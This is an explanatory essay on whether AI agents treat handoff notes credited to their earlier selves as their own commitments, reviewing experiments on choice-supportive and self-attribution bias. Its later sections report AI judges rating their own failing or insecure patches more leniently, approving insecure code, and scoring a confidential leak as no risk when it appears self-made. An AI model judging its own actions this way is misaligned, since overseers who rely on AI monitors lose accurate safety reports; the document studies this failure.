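# Whether an AI instance treats text attributed to its earlier self as its own commitment

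## What a handoff note is, and what it would mean to treat it as one's own commitment

A handoff note is a text that one run of an AI model leaves for a later run to read. AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task, need such notes because many tasks involve more text than a model can process at once. When a run nears that limit, the software around the model can end it and start a fresh run of the same model, which reads the note and continues the task. The note usually lists the work done and the work remaining. It may also state an aim, and the software may introduce the note with words such as "your notes" or "your memory". It is an open question whether a model is more likely to adopt the aims in a text when told that it wrote the text itself than when told that somebody else did. If it is, an agent's goals, including mistaken ones, could persist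 through a long task partly because of how the software introduces them. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by holding a note fixed, changing only its stated author and measuring whether the model adopts the aim, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Why a successor has only text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. In OpenAI's description of one step of an agent's work, the program around the model assembles a prompt and converts it into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model produces new tokens, and the program converts those back into text. The model seems to remember a conversation because the program stores the history and sends it again with every call, as Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*. The history is divided into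 turns, which are blocks marked as coming from the user, the assistant (the model) or another source, such as a tool that has returned a file.

The context window is the limit on how much of this text the model can take in during one call. In March 2026 Waites put it at 200,000 tokens for current models and perhaps a million for the best. An academic paper is roughly 10,000 tokens, so a review of thirty papers overflows most windows. Even before the window is full, models recall information less accurately as the text grows, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

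An instance is one run of a model with its own context. Two instances can have the same weights but no shared memory. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The instance that wrote a handoff note is the predecessor, and the one that reads it is the successor.

The predecessor was also rereading text at every step, but it had the whole record, including its failed attempts, tool outputs and the user's remarks in order, while the successor may have only a page. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) argues that a note passes on conclusions but loses observations whose importance the writer had not recognised. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that firm restrictions can weaken when agents restate them for the next agent. An aim can therefore be lost in a handoff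 for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

Engineers have several ways to carry an agent's work past the limit of its context window. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation in place, and the agent continues from the shortened history. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured note. Anthropic reports that one of its coding systems relied on resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and the engineers dropped the resets. Resets may be rarer with newer models, but compaction raises much the same question, because the model still continues from a text whose origin it cannot see.

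Handoff notes can also be kept in files outside the context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory that persists between sessions, and its built-in instructions require the model to check "your memory directory" before doing anything else and to assume that its context may vanish at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends an opening session that sets up a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading both and ends by updating the log. Anthropic also gives an example outside programming, in which Claude played Pokémon and tracked a creature's progress toward a target level over thousands of game steps. After a reset, it read its notes and continued training sequences that lasted hours.

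### An example note

*Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, includes a structured note that lists the changed files, the last test command, the work completed, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action. The note below is an invented example that also states an aim. In this example, a user has asked an agent to tidy up a program's date-handling code and get its tests passing.

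> I moved date handling into a new module, and the old function, parse_date, now calls the new code. Of the 44 tests, 41 pass, and the three failures involve time zones. The next step is to finish the tests. The aim is to keep the old interface working.

The old interface is the function name, parse_date, that other programs may use to call this code. "Finish the tests" is a task that follows from the user's request and ends at some point. "Keep the old interface alive" is an aim the user never mentioned. The predecessor arrived at it, perhaps after noticing another program that calls parse_date, and left the reason out of the note. This aim has no end point and applies to every later edit. A successor that gets all 44 tests to pass but deletes parse_date as clutter has completed the task and abandoned the aim.

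### What a commitment is

Adopting that aim as a commitment would take more than acting on it once. The most useful account here is the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory, which concerns intention for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes this from the intention with which someone acts and from doing something intentionally. For Bratman, intending to do something means having settled the question of whether to do it. Someone who has decided to move house in June stops asking whether to move, starts looking for a van, and turns down an invitation to spend June abroad. They might well reconsider if they lost their job, but without some such reason they treat the question as settled.

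This is valuable largely because it saves reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea to artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, arguing that an agent with a limited capacity to reason can use its plans to restrict how much further reasoning it has to do. *Proactive AI* (2026) draws on this work in designing conversational agents, and pairs it with Cohen and Levesque's formal account of when a change in an agent's beliefs permits it to give up a goal. An agent needs both, because it would make no progress if it reconsidered everything at every step and could not correct its mistakes if it were unable to reconsider anything.

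A commitment, then, is an aim that an agent acts on without needing to be persuaded again and does not reconsider without a reason. This definition concerns patterns of action, so it leaves aside whether models have intentions in the full human sense. In the example, a committed successor would plan ways to serve the aim, such as writing a test for parse_date that nobody asked for. It would reject a neat solution that required deleting the function. It would reconsider if the user asked to remove the function, or if it searched and found that nothing calls it.

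Bratman's account is difficult to apply to a successor. Ordinarily, the person who forms an intention is also the one who keeps it, and does not usually need to look it up. A successor reads the aim as text, and it can hardly refrain from *re*considering a question that it, as an instance, never considered. The nearest human case is perhaps someone with amnesia who finds a plan in their own handwriting. This leaves two things to measure, whether the successor adopts the aim at all and whether it then keeps the aim under pressure. Authorship might affect either one without affecting the other.

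### Other reasons to follow a note

Uptake means acting on a note's content for any reason, and at least three possible reasons don't involve commitment.

A successor might follow a handoff note out of obedience. Developers train models to follow instructions, and "keep the old interface alive" is phrased as one. If that is the reason, the writer's authority should matter most, and a note from the user should carry more weight than a note from the model itself.

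The successor may instead trust the line as a report that the old interface matters, from a writer who had seen more of the code. It should then be more likely to follow the line the more reliable the writer seems, and it should stop following it on finding that no program calls parse_date. A committed successor would also stop at that discovery, which makes trust and commitment hard to tell apart in this case. The difference appears when the successor has no new evidence and is only tempted, for example by a shorter solution that breaks the old interface. A successor that merely trusts the report would weigh it against convenience each time the matter came up, while a committed one would not reopen the question.

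Another possible explanation is that language models tend to continue a text in the way it began. If the history contains twenty edits that all preserved the old function, a twenty-first that preserves it is the likely next edit, and explaining it doesn't require an aim. This effect should depend more on the amount and form of the preceding text than on its stated author. A short handoff note at the start of an empty context window offers little pattern to continue, so this explanation is less of a confound for handoff notes than for long transcripts.

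Training can make these reasons hard to separate. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model on long runs in which the model's own summaries link one stretch of work to the next, and the final reward covers the summaries as well as the actions. A model trained this way has presumably learned that acting on its own summaries leads to reward. We can't tell from the training alone whether it learned this about summaries it wrote or about summaries in general, because all the summaries in training were its own.

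### The attribution effect

Uptake by itself therefore says little about ownership, and the quantity of interest is a difference. The attribution effect, A, is

A = P(adopts the aim | note credited to itself) − P(adopts the aim | same note credited to another).

In an invented example, 100 successors read the note about parse_date under the heading "You wrote this note in your last session", and 72 of them keep the old interface. Another 100 read it under "Another agent wrote this note", and 60 keep it. Then A = 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. Most of the uptake has nothing to do with ownership, since 60 in 100 keep the interface even when the note is attributed to another agent. An observer who saw only the 72 could easily attribute all of it to a sense of authorship. Even the 0.12 is uncertain, because with 100 runs under each heading the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.25. With 400 runs under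 each heading and the same rates, it would narrow to about 0.05 to 0.19.

The value of A also depends on who the other author is. If 90 of 100 successors kept the interface when the note came from the user, A measured against the user would be −0.18. This would reflect the user's authority and wouldn't show that the model disowns its notes.

A positive A is not necessarily a mistake either. Suppose the successor starts at even odds on whether keeping the old interface serves the user. A predecessor with the same instructions and user might be four times as likely to write such a line if the interface is worth keeping as if it is not (these figures are also invented). Bayes' rule then moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. An unknown agent with unknown instructions might be only one and a half times as likely to write it, which gives a probability of 0.6. The successor would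 be right to give its predecessor's note more credence, even if it felt no loyalty to a former self.

It is less clear how much the shared weights add to this. They make the predecessor's aims easier to predict, but the two instances probably also share blind spots, so the successor is likely to miss errors in the note. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. Arguably, the predecessor is a good source mainly because it had seen the code and knew what the user wanted, and a different model in the same position would have been nearly as good. A fairer comparison would attribute the note either to "you" or to another instance of the same model with the same instructions and evidence. Differences in the writer's reliability could not then explain a positive A.

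### Four ways for a text to be the model's own

"Credited to itself" can refer to a label, position, style or production. A label explicitly attributes text to the model, as in "you wrote this". Position does so implicitly, because text in an assistant turn looks like the model's earlier output, whoever put it there. Developers and experimenters can use this by writing part of the assistant's turn themselves, called a prefill, and letting the model continue from it. Style means recognisable habits, such as favourite words or a way of laying out a list. Production means that the model actually generated the text. Researchers call text the model generated on-policy, and text from another model, a person or an experimenter off-policy.

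In an ordinary conversation the assistant's earlier turns have the position, the style and the history all at once, and nobody needs to add a label. Working agent systems pull these apart. The programmer badlogic (2025), in *Context Compaction Research*, compared how several coding tools handle summaries. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the summary enters the new context under the words "Another language model started to solve this problem". Yet the writer is ordinarily the same model. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Codex compression/compaction*, traced the public code and found that Codex asks the model already at work for the summary and then stores the answer in a user turn. Production points to the model itself, while the label and the position point away from it. (Codex uses this wording only with models from providers other than OpenAI. Conversations with OpenAI's own models go through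 a separate service.)

OpenCode, also in badlogic's comparison, instead creates an assistant message for the summary. Anthropic's memory tool uses the label "your memory" but returns the contents as a tool result, and the developer who stores the files can edit them. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the model that continues the task writes the summary by default, but UK AISI's *Compaction* describes an option to use a different model. These look like engineering decisions, and none of these sources reports whether the choice changes what the successor does.

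A successor receives nothing of its predecessor's computation except the text, so it cannot tell a genuine note from a perfect forgery. In a test by Waites, the software compacted the conversation after a single message, and Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said no. It described the summary in its context accurately, but confidently and wrongly explained it as a briefing that the system had supplied at the start. When Waites added one line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that a successor's beliefs about who wrote a handoff note come largely from the surrounding text.

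### Whom "you" refers to

The label "you wrote this note" is also ambiguous, because "you" can mean different things. If it means the weights, the label is true of the successor, and equally true of every other instance running on those weights at the same moment. If it means the running instance, the label is false. If it means the character, the fairly stable set of dispositions and values that training gives the assistant, the label is true in roughly the way that "the company promised" remains true after the staff have changed. So a model has some reason to read the note as its own if it identifies with its weights or character, and as a stranger's if it identifies with its instance.

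*The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, tested which of these identities models accept. The researchers put a description of one identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. They then offered the model alternatives and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each. The seven descriptions included identity as weights, identity as character, and several controls. Models rated one control, a version of the weights identity with contradictory statements mixed in, well below everything else.

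A follow-up experiment offered models more of these contradictory descriptions. It used six identities, among them weights, instance and character, each in a coherent and a contradictory version, and collected 29,400 ratings from five models: Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. Every coherent identity had a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when a contradictory identity was in the system prompt, models on average rated it above all the alternatives in 36 of 48 combinations, and second in the other twelve. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this, since they preferred the identity in their prompt every time. The effect was weaker but still present in the Claude models and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 often noticed the contradictions in its own prompt and explained them away, for instance as productive tensions. The follow-up found no case in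 which it did the same for an identity that was only offered as an alternative.

This resembles an attribution effect, because the same description scored higher when the prompt presented it as the model's own. But the description also changed position, and system prompts carry authority, so obedience could explain some of the rise. The follow-up gives no error bars, and it ran the Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.2 at its lowest reasoning setting. It also collected ratings of self-descriptions, which is very different from testing work toward an aim. Still, if models lean toward whichever identity the prompt supplies, the same model may interpret "you wrote this note" differently under different system prompts. An experiment might therefore find no attribution effect only because its prompt led the model to identify with the instance.

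## Sticking with an answer labelled as one's own: the change-of-mind experiments

The nearest thing to an experiment on relabelled notes tests a one-letter answer to a geography question, which is much smaller than an aim. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models a question, passed on advice from a second model, and then asked again. The models changed their answers much less often when they could see their first answer. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to a different model. The figures in the July 2025 preprint come mostly from Gemma 3 12B, Google's small open model. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

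### One trial

One printed example asked for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak and offered 16.8 as option a and 25.3 as option b. The model chose b, which is wrong. The researchers made each wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%, which kept Gemma's accuracy at about 75%.

They also recorded how confident the model was, without asking it. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Kumaran and colleagues took the scores for "a" and "b" at the point just after the words "My answer is:" and converted them into a confidence:

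confidence in b = e^(x_b/τ) / (e^(x_a/τ) + e^(x_b/τ))

Here x_a and x_b are the two scores, and τ, the temperature, is a constant that shrinks the gap between them. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers set τ to 3.3, the value at which confidence best matched accuracy on 40,000 separate questions. As a made-up example, if b scored 3.3 higher than a, the confidence in b would be 0.73, compared with 0.96 without the correction.

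The second prompt repeated the question and the model's answer, then added a new user message beginning "You can see above your original answer to the question." The user then told Gemma that another model, trained on the same data and right 70% of the time, had answered "a", and that Gemma was free to change its answer.

The researchers invented this adviser. They varied its supposed accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and had it agree with Gemma, disagree, or give no answer. In half the trials they also hid Gemma's first answer by replacing the letter with "xx", and told Gemma they had done so. Gemma went through 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

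Researchers couldn't run the hidden condition on people, because people remember what they have just answered. When a language model's first answer is hidden, the model has to answer from scratch, while the researchers still have its first answer and confidence on record. A "change of mind" in a hidden trial is a second attempt that came out differently from the first.

### What seeing the first answer did

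The table gives the share of trials in which the final answer differed from the first one.

| Model | Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | all kinds | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | opposing | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | none | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | opposing | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | all kinds | 42.6% | 18.1% |
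| o1-preview | opposing | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it. The trials without advice isolate this bias best. In those trials, Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer, while the averages imply that it changed about one in eight hidden answers.

Its confidence rose too. The researchers compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who starts from the model's first confidence and updates on the advice by Bayes' rule. Without advice, the observer has nothing to update on, so the two should match. They did when the first answer was hidden, with an average gap of 0.001, but Gemma was overconfident by 0.210 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible.

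It is hard to defend this as a sensible use of evidence. A handoff note can carry evidence that its reader lacks, but Gemma's first answer rested on nothing that Gemma lacked the second time, since the question was still there and the weights were the same. (o1-preview is a partial exception. It reasons at length before it answers, so its first answer may sum up reasoning that it does not have in front of it later.)

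GPT-4o shows that the bias can be large but easily overcome by disagreement. It almost never dropped a visible answer that nobody had disputed, but it dropped 83.8% of those that the adviser contradicted. Seeing its earlier answer made GPT-4o much more likely to adopt it, but only slightly more likely to keep it when the adviser disagreed. The researchers attribute this small difference to a ceiling effect, since the model switched so often whether or not it could see the answer.

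### Too much weight on contrary advice

Alongside the stubbornness, Kumaran and colleagues found an opposite error. Suppose Gemma begins with a confidence of 0.73 in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy answers a. The ideal confidence in b is then

(0.73 × 0.3) / (0.73 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.7) = 0.54,

so the model should stay with b, just about. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows in response to opposing advice. A fall of that size would take it from 0.73 to about 0.23, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved it only 1.095 times as far as it should have, so the model wasn't simply credulous.

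An ideal observer with two options switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When the adviser was described as 60% accurate, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.92. Even when the stated accuracy was 50%, labelled in the prompt as chance, the threshold was 0.77. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may have made the models too deferential.

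Seeing its first answer made Gemma more confident in it, although this gave no evidence that the answer was right. After subtracting this boost, the researchers found that Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. The two errors offset each other, so under opposing advice Gemma's confidence was closer to the right level when its answer was visible. It was underconfident by 0.300 with the answer hidden and overconfident by 0.086 with it visible.

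### Three controls

A control experiment tested whether the model was just copying the letter in front of it. The researchers used a task too easy to get wrong, picking the even number out of two, and presented the wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma dropped this planted answer 74.5% of the time, against 8.8% when the visible answer was the one it had really given, so it was evidently still using the question. The test cannot settle whether Gemma also detected that the planted answer was not its own, because that answer was also wrong.

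Another possibility is that text in the context has more influence than knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the first answer and the facts needed to check it were in the context. Gemma changed 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones. This gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, means that most of the bias remained. The paper's main text reports no significant difference in the size of the bias between the two experiments, but one of its figure captions describes the bias as significantly lower.

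The control that matters for handoff notes changed the stated author. The researchers told Gemma that the original answer came from "another LLM (LLM 1) of similar size". Gemma then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, so seeing the answer no longer made a significant difference.

Gemma kept 86.9% of visible answers credited to itself and 66.8% of those credited to another model, so a rough estimate of the attribution effect is about 20 percentage points. The two rates come from separate experiments, but Gemma kept hidden answers at similar rates in both (32.5% and 31.3%), which suggests that little else differed between them.

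Gemma relied on its own first answer and ignored the other model's. If the answers had affected it only as evidence, it should arguably have done the opposite. Its own answer gave it no new information, whereas a different model of similar size would probably be right more often than chance and might have learned latitudes that Gemma hadn't.

### What the relabelling changed

How far this result applies to notes depends on whether the researchers moved the answer when they relabelled it. Their supplement prints only the reworded user message, which describes the answer as "above", just as the ordinary message does, and they mention no change to the assistant's turn. So the answer letter apparently stayed where the model's own words normally appear, and a sentence from the user was enough to override the implication that the model had written it. Labels of this kind barely changed models'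 judgments in experiments on how leniently they judge actions, so the labels' strong effect here may be specific to the task.

However, the new message changed more than the author's name. It also included a warning that the accuracy of LLM 1 was unknown, while the ordinary prompt gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. And it invited Gemma to change "the original answer of LLM 1", which meant assessing someone else's work rather than reconsidering its own. Either change could have made Gemma more willing to give up the answer, even if ownership had no effect.

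Kumaran and colleagues told the model that text in the assistant's turn was someone else's. A label on a handoff note usually has to do the reverse and persuade the model that text outside the assistant's turn is its own. A label may not be able to do this, even if it can lead the model to disown text in the assistant's turn.

### A drive for self-consistency?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, and they point to a similar effect in people. In an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, participants watched a field of moving dots, chose which of two broad directions it was moving in, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates shifted toward the choice they had just made. One explanation is that the mind commits to the choice and discards the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps later actions consistent. This is close to Bratman's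 argument for plans, and Gemma's behaviour outwardly resembles a commitment. It reconsidered a visible answer only when given a reason, and even then only sometimes, though more often when the adviser was described as more reliable.

But in the same paper's discussion, the researchers suggest a less dramatic explanation, that a visible answer may serve as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. On this view, Gemma treats "I answered b" as a sign that there were good grounds for b, and "a model of unknown accuracy answered b" as a sign of very little. Gemma would then be trusting a source mistakenly, since those grounds are no better than the ones it already has, but it wouldn't need any wish to be consistent. The remark about unknown accuracy makes this explanation especially hard to separate from one based on such a wish. A cleaner test would tell Gemma that LLM 1 was right about 75%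 of the time, which is Gemma's own accuracy on these questions. If the bias still didn't appear, that would count against the proxy explanation.

The rise in confidence adds little evidence that the model came to believe its answer more firmly. In the second turn, the researchers calculate confidence from the scores for "a" and "b" after the words "My final answer is:", and those scores also determine which answer the model gives. A model that had only learned to repeat itself, with no view about latitudes, would therefore register as highly confident. Their calibration of the measure does not rule this out, because it used first answers, where there was no earlier answer to repeat.

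A follow-up gives some reason to distinguish believing an answer from being ready to stand by it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then showed them the answer and let them either commit to it or tell a fictitious user "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured prediction of the decision as the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen withheld one, and compared right and wrong answers in the same way. In models that answered without extended reasoning, the median advantage for predicting the decision was 0.13 when they rated themselves on a scale of labelled categories, and 0.018 for confidence computed from the first answer's token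 probabilities. Kumaran did not vary the answer's supposed author, so the result supports the idea that models have a readiness to commit, but not that authorship creates it.

### Results from other models

Kumaran and colleagues found the bias in models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the relabelling control on a model released in 2026. Several related experiments on other models have produced mixed results.

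Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open models, average confidence on a general-knowledge test was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers measured it. GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn in a separate trial, so the effect did not depend on the model having chosen the answer. But at least when they asked for a percentage, they wrote "your answer" for answers in the assistant's turn and "the answer" for those in the user's. Because position and label changed together, we cannot tell from this experiment how much each contributed to the effect.

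Debates between models give the opposite result. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) showed each model its own previous answer and a conflicting one from a peer running on the same weights. On medical questions with the answers labelled by source, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels shifted the balance toward the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. This comparison is fairer than Gemma's because a peer with the same weights is, on average, as reliable as the model itself. The result suggests that labelling an answer as the model's own can do little to make the model keep it when another source disagrees, much as GPT-4o deferred to its adviser. Because Choi and colleagues removed both labels at once, it isn't clear whether the models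 discounted their own answers or overvalued their peers'.

Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the size of the bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and how much context the agent kept, and that larger models may show less of it.

The most serious challenge to the relabelling result comes from a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, recorded the model's answer to a question and its few sentences of reasoning. Ni then replayed that text before giving the model wrong advice, either as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution quoted in the user's message. A correct worked answer protected the model in both cases, even though its position and stated author differed between them. It removed most of the effect of a bare wrong claim and about half the effect of a wrong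 claim with a persuasive argument. Replaying a wrong answer made the model harder to correct. A bare correct note fixed 80% of wrong first answers without the replay and 23% with it.

The two results may be compatible. Gemma saw a single letter, with nothing to assess except its source, while Qwen saw an argument, which can be persuasive regardless of who wrote it. If that explains the difference, authorship should matter most for the parts of a handoff note that come without reasons, such as the line about keeping the old interface working. If the predecessor had named a program that still calls parse_date, the successor could have checked the reason for itself, and the words "you wrote this" would probably have influenced it less.

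## Judging an action more gently when it appears to be one's own

Gemma's attachment to an answer disappeared when researchers told it that another model had given that answer. Such labels have much less influence when a model judges a piece of work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate the same code patches and computer actions in different parts of a conversation. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in an assistant turn than when a user presented it, especially if the judging model had really produced it. The researchers call this tendency to judge an action more gently because it appears to be one's own self-attribution bias. Explicitly stating who had produced the action changed the average rating very little.

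### One patch in three formats

Most of the patches were attempts to fix problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software with tests that check whether a fix works. In an invented example, the function parse_date crashes on dates without a time zone, and a patch makes it assume Greenwich time. The model rates the patch from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (fully correct) in one of three formats.

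| Format | Where the patch stands | What the user asks for | What suggests authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user's turn | A rating of "a proposed code patch" | Nothing |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | A rating of "the above patch" | Position |
| Same turn | In the same assistant turn as the rating | A new patch, then a rating of "your patch" | Position and the word "your" |

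In the previous-turn format, the researchers insert the patch into the assistant's turn themselves, so they can use either the model's own patch or someone else's without changing the layout. This format tests position more cleanly than the same-turn format, where the request also includes an explicit label. The researchers also tried several baseline wordings, including "another model wrote this" and "judge this fairly", and saw only minor changes.

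Other tasks concerned risk. In one, the researchers planted code comments telling the model to write something insecure, such as a database query open to attack, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. The models then rated the security risk or decided whether to approve the patch. Other tasks simulated computer use, in which an assistant might click a link in a phishing email or forward a confidential document.

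### What position did to the ratings

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(r_pass > r_fail) + ½ P(r_pass = r_fail)

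A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.5. Suppose a judge rates two passing patches 9 and 7, and two failing patches 4 and 3. The AUROC is 1, and it would stay at 1 if the judge added a point to every rating. But if the judge raises only the 4, to an 8, that failing patch ranks above the passing patch rated 7. One of the four pairs of a passing and a failing patch is now in the wrong order, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. Leniency therefore lowers the AUROC when it lifts failing patches above passing ones, but not when it raises every rating equally.

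When a model judged its own patches, the AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline format to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means a failing patch outranked a passing one in roughly 1 pair in 100 at baseline, and in 8 and 11 pairs in 100 in the other two formats. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 has little room to rise.

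In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure patches when the patches appeared to be their own. Individual ratings sometimes moved from one end of the scale to the other. Claude Opus 4 occasionally rated the risk of a real leak of confidential information at 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, and at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals toward leniency were five to ten times as common as reversals toward harshness.

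When researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated insecure code, the bias did not change consistently.

### What the label did

In the comparison most like a handoff note, the insecure patches stayed in the user's turn and only the stated author changed. The prompt attributed the patch to the judging model, to a different model, or to nobody. Each model's average risk ratings under these three versions were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale. When the same model's patch appeared in an assistant turn instead, its risk rating dropped well below those averages.

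This is considerable evidence against a strong attribution effect for handoff notes. The judging model had written these patches, but truthfully telling it "you wrote this" produced little of the leniency that came from placing them in an assistant turn. Perhaps the models didn't believe the label. A user can type anything, while text in an assistant turn is usually the model's own, so placement may be more convincing evidence of authorship. But models would have the same reason to doubt a handoff note with a heading such as "your notes".

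A later experiment found a reliable effect about as large as this average shift of up to half a point. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated these sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every model chose from the same sentences, the sets carried no writing style. The researchers described each set either as "your own selection" or as the choice of "another language model", and each description was false half the time. Sets with the self label scored 0.43 points higher on average. All ten models favored the sets labeled as their own, and who had actually chosen a set made no significant difference.

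Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with ratings the same judges had given without any label. Six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets credited to another model. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for sets labelled as its own. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for sets labelled as its own (−0.02) but lowered its scores for those credited to another model by 0.34 points. Its attribution effect, as defined earlier, would be positive even though the self label did not raise its scores. An experiment on handoff notes would therefore need a third version with no stated author, because otherwise distrust of notes credited to others could be mistaken for attachment to one's own.

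The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top of a seven-point scale, and half a point in ten is 5%. Other tests of labels give smaller figures:

- Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. The self label raised the overall score by 0.196 points, about 2% of the scale. It *lowered* the score for feasibility.
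- Anthropic told Claude models that either Claude or another frontier model had produced a record of an agent's behaviour. In fact, every record came from a weaker model that was not among those tested. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured the supposed Claude by less than 0.2 points in ten. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt reminded them that they were Claude.
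- In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, running as coding agents, graded 25 pieces of Python code under randomly assigned author names. Neither meaningfully favoured code credited to its own company's model.

(The "other frontier model" in Anthropic's test and the rival agent in Free Systems' test have reputations of their own, so "you" against "another model" is the better comparison for a handoff note.)

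As with Gemma's bare letter and Qwen's worked solution, labels seem to matter most where there is least to check. An aim such as keeping the old interface working is arguably closer to a choice of story ingredients than to a patch with tests, because a successor can't test the aim by running it. The label may therefore influence aims more than it influenced patches, although these experiments all measured scores, not whether a model adopted anything.

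### The grid of judges and authors

Position had a strong effect on the models' judgments of their own patches, but it was often not enough by itself to produce leniency. Khullar and colleagues had the models judge their own and one another's work. For each pairing of judge and author, they measured the average change in rating when a text moved from the user's turn to an assistant turn. The leniency was concentrated in the pairings where a model judged its own work, and it was weak or absent in many of the others.

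Real authorship alone also had little effect. A reader of the researchers' online post, *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked whether models go easier on their own work, and the researchers replied with a grid of baseline ratings that showed minimal leniency toward a model's own patches in the user's turn. The large effect appeared only when the model had written the patch and the patch's position in the conversation implied that it had. This also counts against shared blind spots as the explanation, because a model that couldn't see the faults in its own code should have missed them in the user's turn too.

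Another reader wondered whether the effect comes from having the patch in the context twice. Repetition might contribute, but it would affect every author's patches and so would not produce a diagonal. The researchers think models must recognise their own text in some way, and *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes such recognition of code to surface cues.

The paper is unclear about which model judged the patches and what the judge was told. It reports an AUROC of 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats when the judge had not written the patches, against 0.92 and 0.89 when it had. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but a figure caption says GPT-5 wrote all the patches, with GPT-5 judging them in one case and Claude in the other. If so, the comparison changed the judge rather than the author, and Claude may just be the better judge. The grid guards against this because each model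 appears in it as both judge and author. But the appendix says that in the grid experiments the researchers *told* the judge that a different model had generated the text. If they did, that label could account for some of the difference between the diagonal and the other cells.

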